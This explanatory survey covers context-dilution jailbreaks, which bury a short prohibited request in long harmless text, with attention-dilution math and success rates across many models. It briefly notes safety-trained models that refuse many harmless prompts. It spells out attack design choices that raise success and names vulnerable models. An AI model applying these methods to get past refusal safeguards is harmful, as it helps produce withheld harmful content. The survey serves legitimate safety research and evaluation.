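# Jailbreaks that hide a short harmful request in long harmless text

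## What is a context-dilution jailbreak?

A context-dilution jailbreak is a prompt that places a short harmful request in a long, otherwise harmless text to get a language model to answer it. The request is stated in plain words, and a model that would normally refuse it sometimes answers when it is surrounded by pages of ordinary prose. A jailbreak, more generally, is any input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to withhold. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition, in which there is a given model, a harmful goal G and a judge that compares the model's output with G. The attacker looks for any prompt P, of any length, that makes the judge return "true".

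Language models measure text length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that a token averages about four characters in English and that 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. The context window is the number of tokens a model can handle at one time, counting both the input and the reply. Anthropic compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Google Cloud's *Long context* gives 8,000 tokens as a typical limit for older models and one million as the standard for Gemini, which is about eight novels of average length. Several models listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page also take a million tokens, which leaves room for a great deal of text around a single sentence.

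An aligned model is a language model trained to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that "alignment" often covers much more, but jailbreak researchers mostly use the word in this narrow sense. Developers produce aligned models by fine-tuning, which is further training after the model has learned to predict text, for instance on examples of good answers or on human ratings. The part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline prohibited requests is called refusal training. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a two-step mechanism in which the model identifies a request as harmful, then refuses to carry it out. Surrounding the request with long text could interfere with either step.

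### The parts of the prompt

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, divide any jailbreaking prompt into an "unsafe prototype" and a "jailbreaking context". The unsafe prototype is the portion that expresses the user's harmful intent, openly or by implication. The jailbreaking context is whatever the attacker adds to get past the model's safeguards, and it can stand on either side, so a complete prompt has the form

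preceding context + unsafe prototype + succeeding context

with one of the two contexts possibly empty. In a context-dilution jailbreak the unsafe prototype is the harmful span, a short stretch that states the prohibited request, and the context on both sides is padding, meaning harmless text that may or may not share the request's topic. The scheme of Hu and colleagues is wider than this. Their jailbreaking context can be a role-play scenario, a string of gibberish or a series of harmful examples.

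Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, build test inputs from the same three parts and set the size of each. In a text of L words with a harmful span of n words, the other L − n words are padding. A fraction p of the padding goes before the span and the rest goes after it, so the text opens with the request at p = 0 and closes with it at p = 100%. The span's share of the text is s = n/L. A 20-word request makes up 10% of a 200-word text but only 0.1% of a 20,000-word text. Chen and colleagues call this fall in s "proportional dilution" to distinguish it from any effect of length itself, since a text that repeats the same harmful request throughout can be very long without diluting it.

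### Two aims that conflict

The attacker needs two things from the model. It must not refuse, and it must answer the request instead of the padding. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives*, who call the padding a "carrier article", combine the two aims in a single quantity for the attacker to minimise:

loss = α·R + β·(1 − J)

Here R records whether the model refused, J measures how far the reply addresses the prohibited request, and α and β weight the two terms. A refusal scores badly on both terms. A fluent essay about the padding's topic scores perfectly on the first but badly on the second, and doesn't help the attacker.

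One change to the prompt can push the two terms in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues expect longer padding, or padding less related to the request, to help avoid a refusal. But the same changes make the model more likely to respond only to the padding, in which case it neither refuses the request nor produces anything harmful. Their formulation therefore also caps the padding's length.

*TrustLDM* (2026), a test of language diffusion models (systems that refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word), reports an example of the second aim failing. When a long text followed the harmful request, some models drifted from answering the request to describing the effects mentioned in the later text. Zou and colleagues saw something similar with a different attack in 2023. When they attached an unusually long string of tokens to a request, GPT-4 more often failed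 to understand the input and asked for clarification instead of refusing or answering.

### Counting successes

Replies like these are why two measures should be kept separate. The non-refusal rate is the fraction of prohibited requests the model did not decline, whether or not its answer was harmful. The attack success rate is the fraction that a judge finds the model fulfilled. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports both. A reply counts as a non-refusal if its opening matches nothing on a list of stock refusal phrases, and as a successful attack if a trained classifier judges that it carries out the harmful goal. The gap between the two rates includes replies that neither refused the request nor fulfilled it.

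Phrase matching takes little compute, but it makes errors in both directions. A model may open with an apology and then comply, or it may use none of the listed phrases and write something irrelevant. Mazeika and colleagues included both cases in a preliminary test for judges, using replies that begin with a refusal and then exhibit the behaviour, and "random benign paragraphs". Many judges from earlier work did poorly on the test. The benign paragraphs matter most for context dilution, because a reply about the padding is also benign text that phrase matching will count as a non-refusal. Mazeika and colleagues also found that phrase-based success rates could shift by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model was allowed to write, which earlier papers had not standardised.

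Chao and colleagues measured these errors by running six judges on 300 pairs of prompts and replies, with the majority vote of three experts as the correct label. Phrase matching agreed with the experts on 56.0% of the pairs and flagged 64.2% of the harmless ones as successful jailbreaks. The HarmBench classifier had 78.3% agreement and 26.8% false alarms. Llama-3-70B, a general language model given instructions for judging, had 90.7% agreement and 11.6% false alarms. The best judges came fairly close to the experts' agreement with one another, which was about 95%.

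Even reliable judges apply different standards. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt to comply as a success even if the result is faulty, such as a program that would not run, because they want to measure the model's safeguards separately from its competence. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on defences, instructs its judge to label a reply "harmful" only if it materially assists the request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard still, in which the judge scores replies from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counts.

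Whether a paper counts goals or individual prompts matters as much. Wang and colleagues try up to 50 different prompts for each harmful goal, and their headline rate is the share of goals for which at least one prompt works. They also report the share of individual prompts that succeed. If exactly one prompt in 50 worked for every goal, the first rate would be 100% and the second 2%. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same judge and count the same thing.

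Most experiments take their prohibited requests from three public collections. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 of them purely textual, and a standard procedure for scoring replies. JailbreakBench has 100 misuse behaviours, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic to test whether a model refuses too readily. About 18% of JailbreakBench's behaviours come from AdvBench, and 27% come from HarmBench and a related competition. A paper that names a benchmark may not use all of it. Shah and colleagues, for example, used 80 behaviours under the name HarmBench.

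### How it differs from other jailbreaks

The most similar attack is many-shot jailbreaking. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (NeurIPS 2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues fill the context window with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They put the real request last and send the whole dialogue to the model as a single message. The attack appears to rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input and continue it. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. The probability of a harmful reply rose with the number of examples, n. On average, its negative logarithm followed C·n^(−α) + K, where C, α and K are constants that depend on the model and the task, so each doubling of n shrinks the part above K by the same factor. The examples did not have to share the topic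 of the final request, provided they were varied enough.

Many-shot and context-dilution jailbreaks both place a short harmful request in a very long text, but they surround it with different material. A many-shot prompt supplies demonstrations of harmful compliance for the model to imitate, while context dilution uses harmless padding that gives the model nothing to imitate. Shah and colleagues argue that an input filter can find explicitly harmful material throughout a many-shot prompt, but only in the harmful span of a diluted one.

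Optimised suffixes work differently from padding, by making the model likely to begin its reply with agreement. Zou and colleagues use a search algorithm to choose these short strings, which are 20 tokens long in their main experiments. The search requires access to the internals of at least one open model, though the resulting suffixes often work on other models. Padding is readable prose and can be written without that access.

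Context dilution leaves the wording of the request unchanged, while some other attacks disguise it, for example by translating the request into a language that is rare in the training data. Fixed disguises seem to have lost most of their effectiveness against recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested three Anthropic models, describes static obfuscation as "near-fully neutralised", although attacks that adapt over repeated attempts still got through. Fu and colleagues study an attack between dilution and disguise, which scatters fragments of a request through a long text and ends with a neutral question. No passage states the harmful goal, so the model has to piece it together. As a control, they also place the complete request in the long text, which is close to a context-dilution prompt.

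A context-dilution jailbreak needs only one message, while gradual escalation takes many. In gradual escalation, the attacker moves from harmless questions to harmful ones, or keeps asking after a refusal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that refused at first became substantially more likely to comply as the user persisted. Dilution may contribute, because these conversations grow long. But earlier requests and the model's partial concessions also stay in the context window and can influence later replies, and the paper does not attribute the effect to accumulated context alone.

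A context-dilution jailbreak differs from third-party prompt injection in who the attacker is. In a context-dilution jailbreak, the user writes the entire prompt and wants the harmful answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types the malicious input, from indirect injection, where the attacker hides it in outside material, such as a web page, that the model later reads for someone else. The user is the victim of an indirect injection. Wang and colleagues also describe placing their own request in the carrier article as "injecting" it, which can be confusing.

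### The idea from 2024 to 2026

Context-dilution jailbreaks followed the growth of context windows, which Anil and colleagues trace over 2023 from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. They chose many-shot jailbreaking as a simple case for studying what longer inputs made possible. In August 2024 Wang and colleagues dropped that attack's harmful examples and put a harmless article around the request, reasoning that it would draw away the model's attention, the numerical weight it gives each part of its input. Hu and colleagues measured that weighting in several kinds of jailbreak in July 2025. That October *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, listed "context saturation" as a separate type, but described its aim as pushing a model towards the limit of its window, which dilution does not require. A month later Shah and colleagues tried to isolate the effect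 of length by using only harmless text on the request's topic, and named their attack NINJA, short for "needle-in-haystack jailbreak". In August 2026 Chen and colleagues extended the question to guardrails, the separate classifiers that label a model's inputs and outputs safe or unsafe. By September, *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a paper on a different kind of defence, treated it as background that long harmless context by itself weakens safety behaviour, citing two studies from 2025.

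## How does a short request lose weight in a long text?

Most large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each input token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Only attention moves information between tokens. A prohibited request can therefore affect the reply only if attention carries information about it, directly or through other tokens, to the last token of the prompt, where the reply begins.

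### Queries, keys and the softmax

The parts of a layer that do this are called attention heads, and they work side by side. Vaswani and colleagues used eight in each layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 in each of its 126 layers, or 16,128 altogether, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

From each token's vector, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, and divides by the square root of the number of components. The result is a score, which is high when the query and key match well. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights:

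wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, however long the text is. But each token added to the text increases the denominator, which slightly lowers the weights of all the other tokens, even unrelated ones. In models that generate text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The last token of the prompt attends to the whole text, so its weights are spread over the most tokens.

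### The attention share of a harmful span

The attention share is the fraction of a head's total weight that falls on the harmful span. It has a simple formula if every padding token gets the same score, c, and every token of the span scores d points higher. In a text of n tokens with a span of m tokens, the span contributes m·e^(c+d) to the denominator and the padding contributes (n − m)·e^c. Dividing through by e^c gives

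attention share = m·e^d / (m·e^d + n − m)

When d = 0, the share is m/n, the span's proportion of the text. When d = 3, each token in the span counts as much as about 20 padding tokens, because e³ ≈ 20.

For a 20-token request with d = 3, m·e^d is about 402. In a 200-token text, the padding adds 180 to this, so the request gets 69% of the weight. In a 20,000-token text, the padding adds 19,980, and the request's share falls to 2.0%. The share falls because there are 111 times as many padding tokens, while the request and its lead over each of them stay the same.

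| Tokens in the text (n) | Attention share at d = 3 | d needed for a 69% share |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 69% | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 16.9% | 5.4 |
| 20,000 | 2.0% | 7.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 11.6 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for d. If A is the share to maintain,

d = ln((n − m)/m) + ln(A/(1 − A))

Once the text is much longer than the span, the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove the same requirement for a single target token in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* and call the loss of weight "score dilution".

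They also measured it in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which had to find one faulty entry in a bank's transaction log or one faulty line in a body of code. Averaged over all layers and heads, attention to the faulty entry fell from 46% in a 512-token log to 4% in a 9,560-token log. Attention to the faulty line fell from 64% at 512 tokens to 12% at 10,000. With a constant d, the formula predicts about 4% and 8% for the longer texts, which is close for such a crude model. Accuracy also fell, from 36% to 1% on the logs and from 50% to 10% on the code.

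### Why attention must eventually disperse

A model could avoid this loss if its scores kept growing with the text. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that, in a standard transformer, they can't. The proof starts from the spread, δ, which is the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. If the spread stays below some fixed δ, no token's weight can exceed

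e^(δ/θ) / n

where θ is the softmax temperature, a number that divides every score before the exponential (1 in ordinary attention). As n grows this ceiling falls towards zero for every token, including the most relevant one.

The theorem shows that the spread has a fixed limit. It assumes that the tokens come from a finite vocabulary, that every layer is a continuous function, that the temperature is above zero, and that the head attends to the whole text. A finite vocabulary has finitely many starting vectors, so they all fit in a bounded region. The output of a softmax head is a weighted average, so it stays in the region that contains its values, and a continuous function maps a closed, bounded region to another one. The queries and keys, and therefore their scores, stay bounded after any number of layers, however long the text is.

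Veličković and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a single attention head trained to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 70.1% with 512 and 12.4% with 16,384. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

How soon this matters in a real model depends on the spread, δ. On a file of roughly 4,000 tokens, the average spread was 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B, two open Google models. A span's lead can't exceed the spread, so a head with an average spread could not reach the 7.7 points in the worked example. But the widest spreads were 14.78 and 32.74. For a spread of 14.78, the ceiling on a single token's weight doesn't fall below 1, the maximum possible weight, until the text passes about 2.6 million tokens. For 32.74, that takes over 100 trillion tokens. The theorem guarantees dispersion eventually,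 but it doesn't show that every head disperses within today's context windows.

Some designs fall outside its assumptions. Hard attention puts all the weight on the top-scoring token, local attention covers only nearby tokens, and some other kinds don't require the weights to sum to 1. Veličković and colleagues note that these designs have had less success at large scale than the ordinary transformer.

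### Uneven padding

The formula gives all padding the same score, but in a real text a few high-scoring tokens can outweigh thousands of low-scoring ones. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement that gave a four-digit code for a noun and asked the model for the code. When the rest of the text was neutral, such as random words or a repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 100% of the time at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When the rest consisted of statements in the same format, some of which gave a different code for the same noun, accuracy was 11% to 21% at the same lengths.

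The neutral result fits the formula if neutral tokens score far below the target. With a score gap of d = 12 instead of 3, a 20-token span in a 20,000-token text still gets 99.4% of the weight. Length alone therefore doesn't determine how much weight a request loses.

The logarithmic rule also changes when scores are uneven. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, count the tokens N(t) that score within t points of the highest. To keep attention concentrated, a model would have to multiply its scores by a factor on the order of the largest value of ln N(t)/t. This factor is proportional to ln n if all the other tokens score below the highest by the same amount. It can grow faster than ln n if many tokens score close to the highest, and more slowly if few do.

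### Heads that retrieve one passage

Some heads are also better than others at finding a single passage. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked a question that only this sentence answered. They looked for heads that put their largest weight on the token the model was copying into its answer. Only 3% to 6% of heads did this for more than a tenth of the hidden sentence on average. Disabling the top 50 or so heads, about 5% of the total, pushed every model's retrieval score below 50 out of 100, while disabling random heads lowered it much less. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads found at least part of the sentence in every text.

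The average attention to a harmful span across all heads can be very low even when a few heads put most of their weight on it. Retrieval heads may not do this for a prohibited request, however. The question in the experiment tells the model what to look for, and a context-dilution prompt need not contain such a cue. Refusal also requires the model to recognise what a request means rather than copy its words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that tests based on copying can miss heads that retrieve by meaning.

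Even when a model finds the right passage, it may give it too little weight. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to name the document that answers a query. With 5,000 documents in the input, at least one head in a key layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries. But the document's share of that layer's attention output fell from 91% with 500 documents to 6% with 5,000 and 1% with 10,000. Later layers receive the weighted sum, not the ranking, so a top-ranked document can still be lost among thousands of others.

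### Attention sinks

Attention heads often put much of their weight on tokens that carry little meaning, usually the first token of the input. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) called these tokens "attention sinks". Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token. The share of heads that put an average of at least 80% of their weight on it was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B.

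The first token's value vector tends to be very small, so a head that attends mainly to it adds almost nothing to the token it is updating. Barbero and colleagues argue that this helps keep the vectors of different tokens from blending together over many layers. When they removed the first token from prompts to Gemma 7B, changing a single word disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Attention concentrated more on the first token in models trained on longer texts, and this pattern was almost absent in those trained on 128-token texts.

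A sink adds a large fixed term to the denominator of the attention share. Suppose the first token takes 80% of the weight in the 200-token example and its score stays the same as the text grows. The span's share is then 14% at 200 tokens, 8.5% at 2,000 and 1.8% at 20,000. The sink lowers the share at every length but also slows its fall, to a factor of about 8 instead of 35. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues measured a fall of only 3.0 to 5.1 times in six guardrails as the text grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, far less than a constant d would give without a sink.

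Removing the attention sink would not necessarily return its weight to the request. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which an artificial sink replaced the first token as the main sink in some attention heads but not in others. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a modified model put less weight on the first token than an ordinary model did, but relied more on the end of its context.

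### How small a share is enough?

Even an accurate attention share is not enough to predict whether a model refuses, because a head's output also depends on the values that the attention weights multiply. Suppose the values in the harmful span carry a warning signal of size v and the rest of the text carries none. The head's output then contains 0.69v at 200 tokens and 0.02v at 20,000. The model refuses both prompts if later layers need only 0.01v to start a refusal, but only the short one if they need 0.1v.

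Liu found a threshold of this kind in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Errors stayed rare until attention to the hidden statement fell to about 35% in the eight heads that focused on it most. Below that, errors rose steeply. The threshold differed between models, and Liu did not alter attention directly to test whether it caused the errors. The task also required an exact four-digit code, whereas a refusal needs only some indication that the text contains a prohibited request. A model might therefore still refuse when much less of its attention is on the request.

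The lead d also depends on the request's position and the model's training, not just on the request's wording. Tokens in the harmful span attend only to what comes before them, so if the request opens the text, they attend to no padding. Early layers can then represent the request's meaning almost as they would in a short prompt, and later heads compute their scores from that representation. Training that makes harmful requests stand out in that representation would raise d, but the formula doesn't show how much refusal training has raised it in a given model.

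## How often does the strategy work, and on which models?

Headline success rates range from 29% to 77% in the two studies that designed context-dilution attacks, but both used small or older models. Fu and colleagues found that most newer models almost never complied with a prohibited request placed in up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. However, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied with 45 out of 100 requests.

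### Many attempts at the same goal

In 2024 Wang and colleagues tested their carrier articles on four models that developers have since replaced. They tried 50 prompts for each of JailbreakBench's 100 goals. At least one prompt worked for 76 goals on Vicuna-13B (13 billion parameters), 49 on Llama-2-7B (7 billion), 77 on GPT-3.5 and 50 on GPT-4, an average of 63%. They instructed the language model that wrote the main part of each article to produce about 150 words, so the padding was short by later standards.

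The number of attempts accounts for much of these rates. If each prompt for a goal works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N prompts works is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A 2% chance of success per prompt gives a 33% chance of at least one success after 20 prompts and 64% after 50. If every goal were equally hard, a 1.4% chance per prompt over 50 prompts would be enough to produce GPT-4's result of 50%.

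Some goals were harder than others. If each prompt had a 1.4% chance of working for every goal, the success rate would be 24% after 20 prompts and still climbing steadily. The measured rate instead rose quickly, slowed after about 20 prompts, and levelled off at around 45% for GPT-4 and Llama-2. This suggests that many prompts worked for some goals and almost none for others. In a separate test with about 25 prompts per request, every prompt for one prohibited request worked on GPT-4, but fewer than 5% worked for another. Wang and colleagues stopped at 50 prompts because further prompts almost never worked for goals on which the first 50 had failed.

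When goals differ this much, an average success rate per prompt can't predict the result of many attempts. Suppose p is 20% for half the goals and zero for the rest. After 50 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly achieved the first half and none of the second, so the overall rate is 50%. Putting the average p of 10% into the formula would give 99.5%. Shah and colleagues avoid this error by estimating p for each goal from 100 runs, applying the formula to each goal, and then averaging the results.

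They used this calculation to compare using a fixed number of tokens for more attempts with using them for longer padding. At every budget, some padding did better than none. With 10,000 tokens, the best padding length was about 1,000 tokens, which allows nine attempts, compared with 100 without padding. With 50,000 tokens, it was about 10,000, which allows five attempts, compared with 500. The budget doesn't count the resources needed to write the padding. Even so, if five padded prompts do better than 500 plain ones, repeated attempts alone can't explain the attack's success.

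### Gains over the request alone

Measuring the effect of padding also requires the success rate for the same requests without it. Shah and colleagues measured both rates on their 80 HarmBench behaviours. They also ran two other attacks for comparison, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request until the target complies.

| Model | Request alone | NINJA | PAIR | Many-shot |
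|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 22.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 15.3% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 41.3% | 12.5% |

With padding, the attack succeeded on about 28 more of the 80 behaviours on Llama, about 15 more on Qwen, and only about five more on Gemini. With 80 behaviours, each success rate has a standard error of roughly five percentage points, so the rise on Gemini and the fall on Mistral could both be chance. Shah and colleagues call Gemini notably robust and say the reason is hard to determine without knowing how Google trained it.

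Mistral refused less often as the padding grew, but it did not produce more harmful answers. Shah and colleagues conclude that the longer text made the model worse at carrying out the request. The padding also had fewer refusals to remove, because Mistral already fulfilled more than half of the requests when asked directly.

NINJA had a higher success rate than PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking on three of the four models, but these are weak baselines. PAIR did worse than the request alone on three models, and many-shot jailbreaking did worse on two. On Mistral, the request alone succeeded more often than any of the three attacks. In the PAIR runs, each target model also served as the attacker, so models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had to rewrite the requests used against them. This may explain some of PAIR's low success rates. Many-shot jailbreaking was a stronger baseline on Gemini, where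 its 50.0% success rate was well above NINJA's 28.8%. This suggests that Gemini was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless padding.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with PAIR, using published results rather than rerunning it. In those results, PAIR did not necessarily have 50 attempts per goal. Its success rate averaged 44% across the four models, against 63% for carrier articles. The difference was small on GPT-3.5 (71% against about 77%) and larger on GPT-4 (34% against 50%). AIM, a widely shared role-play prompt, did better than carrier articles on Vicuna but failed every time on the other three models.

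### Sixteen models with documents from the web

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests a wider set of models. It has 1,543 cases, with texts averaging 5,424 words. Crowd workers collected documents by searching the web for safety-related keywords, then wrote instructions meant to draw an unsafe reply. The tasks include summarising, rewriting and role-play, and the safety categories range from illegal activities to biased opinions.

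These cases are closer to everyday work with long documents than to a context-dilution attack. The documents cover the same sensitive subject as the instruction, so a model can take unsafe material from them instead of supplying it itself. Some of the instructions are also much milder than the requests in HarmBench or AdvBench.

All 16 models were less safe with the document than with the instruction alone, and only the two Claude 3.5 models scored above 55% for safety with the document. But Lu and colleagues scored the two conditions differently. They ran each long case twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. They ran the instruction alone only once, so there was one chance of an unsafe reply instead of two.

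If a model is safe with probability q on the instruction alone, the document changes nothing, and the two long runs are independent, this rule would give a long score of q². Two replies to the same instruction probably tend to agree, which would keep the score above q². A score well below q² is therefore good evidence that the document made the model less safe. The last column of this table gives q² for ten of the models.

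| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe in both long runs | Score if only the double test mattered (q²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3% | 48.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20% |
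| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 12.3% | 16% |

The double test could account for nearly all of the drop on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mixtral and Mistral, but it leaves about 40 points unexplained on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This matches the NINJA results, where padding helped the attacker most on Llama and Qwen and not at all on Mistral.

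A model's safety on short requests did not reliably predict its safety with documents. Llama-3.1-8B ranked second of eight open models for safety when given the instruction alone, but seventh when the text was included. In the illegal-activities category, which is closest to the requests in jailbreak benchmarks, it was safe in 9.9% of the long cases, compared with 84.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues scored replies with a group of three cooperating language models that was 92% accurate on their test set, so judging errors are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

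Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *LongSafety*, tested models with multiple-choice questions on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Closed commercial models again did better than most open ones, although extra safety training on long texts helped some open models match them.

### Requests stated in full and requests in fragments

The strongest evidence that newer models resist dilution comes from the control condition in Fu and colleagues' study. They placed each of the first 100 AdvBench requests, word for word, at a random point in the text of a book, with a neutral question at the end. They tested 15 models at three lengths, the shortest of which had no book text. In the other conditions, they split each request into two to four fragments.

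| Average share of safe replies | No padding | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two complementary fragments | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Chain of three fragments | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

When the text stated the request in full, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking gave 100% safe replies at all three lengths. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell to 92%, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 72% at 16,000 tokens and to 55% at 64,000. Excluding Gemini 3 Flash, the average at 64,000 tokens was 97%. The larger Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 96%, so the whole model family does not share the weakness. Gemini 3 Flash's 45-point drop is larger than the 35-point effect that Shah and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B,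 even though the padding had nothing to do with the request.

Only the judge's top score counted as unsafe, so a response counted as safe whether the model refused the request or overlooked it. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on harmless requests presented in the same way. It recovered a fully stated request 95% of the time without padding but only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens. Some of its 99% safety score on harmful requests at that length may therefore come from missing the request.

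Splitting the request had a much larger effect than padding it. With no padding, splitting lowered the average safety score from 100% to 55% across the three designs. Adding 64,000 tokens of padding lowered it by another 13 points. Some models became safer with padding; for example, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking's score rose from 57% to 69% on the two-fragment prompts.

Fu and colleagues conclude that models refuse harmful requests less reliably when they have to infer the goal. GPT-oss-20b recovered harmless goals from fragments in 95% to 100% of cases, so difficulty in combining the fragments doesn't explain the gap. The model's written reasoning also supports their conclusion. At 16,000 tokens, it failed to identify the assembled goal as harmful in 72.7% of replies when the model had little time to reason, and in 13.0% with high reasoning effort. On the larger GPT-oss-120b, more reasoning effort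 raised the safety score for fragmented requests at 64,000 tokens from 12% to 63%.

However, the fragments could include technical details that the fully stated request did not. A model could therefore produce a harmful answer to a fragmented prompt partly by repeating those details, but would have to supply them itself when the request appeared in full. Some of the gap may reflect this difference instead of a failure to recognise the goal. In addition, another language model found a sign of harmful intent in at least one fragment in 53.7% of the sets, so even a model that judged each fragment separately would have had some warning in those sets.

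Additional safety training only partly closed the gap. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, responded safely to 72.0% of fully stated requests. Two versions with added safety training, SafePATH and STAR-1, responded safely to all of them, but to only 82.3% and 55.0% of fragmented requests, respectively. In a test of harmless requests, SafePATH refused 41.2% of the prompts and STAR-1 refused 36.4%, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

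### Why the results differ so much

Fu and colleagues found low failure rates partly because they tested newer models, but the design of the test matters at least as much. GPT-4o mini was safe on 97% of fully stated requests at 64,000 tokens in their study, but on only 37.1% of long cases in Lu and colleagues' benchmark. Length can't explain the gap, since the benchmark's texts were far shorter. The benchmark's instructions were much harder for the model to handle safely, and it scored only 64.2% even when they were given on their own. The double test lowered the long score further.

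NINJA differs from Fu and colleagues' control condition in several ways that could each favour the attacker. NINJA's padding shares the request's topic, the request comes first, and the prompt presents it as the user's own instruction. Fu and colleagues surround the request with unrelated text, place it at a random position, and ask a different question at the end. Their judge is also stricter than the HarmBench classifier.

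The requests differ too. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash fulfilled about 23% of the HarmBench behaviours without padding, so many of these behaviours were already near the boundary of what the models would refuse. All 15 models in Fu and colleagues' study handled all 100 AdvBench requests safely without padding. A small loss of refusal behaviour would therefore change more outcomes on HarmBench than on AdvBench. Neither paper tested the same models with both designs, so we don't know how much the model, the request and the padding each contribute.

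Even a perfect score in Fu and colleagues' study doesn't rule out success by a persistent attacker. A model that resists all 100 single attempts could still plausibly have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. If that rate were the same for every request, an attacker who tried one request 50 times would succeed at least once 78% of the time. Wang and colleagues' curves suggest that failures would instead cluster on a few requests the model is weak against, which would make the true figure much lower. A fair comparison with their carrier articles would still need 50 varied prompts for each request.

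### Current flagship models

No one appears to have published measurements of how the current flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google respond to one prohibited request as the harmless text around it grows. Those models include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Google's Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026.

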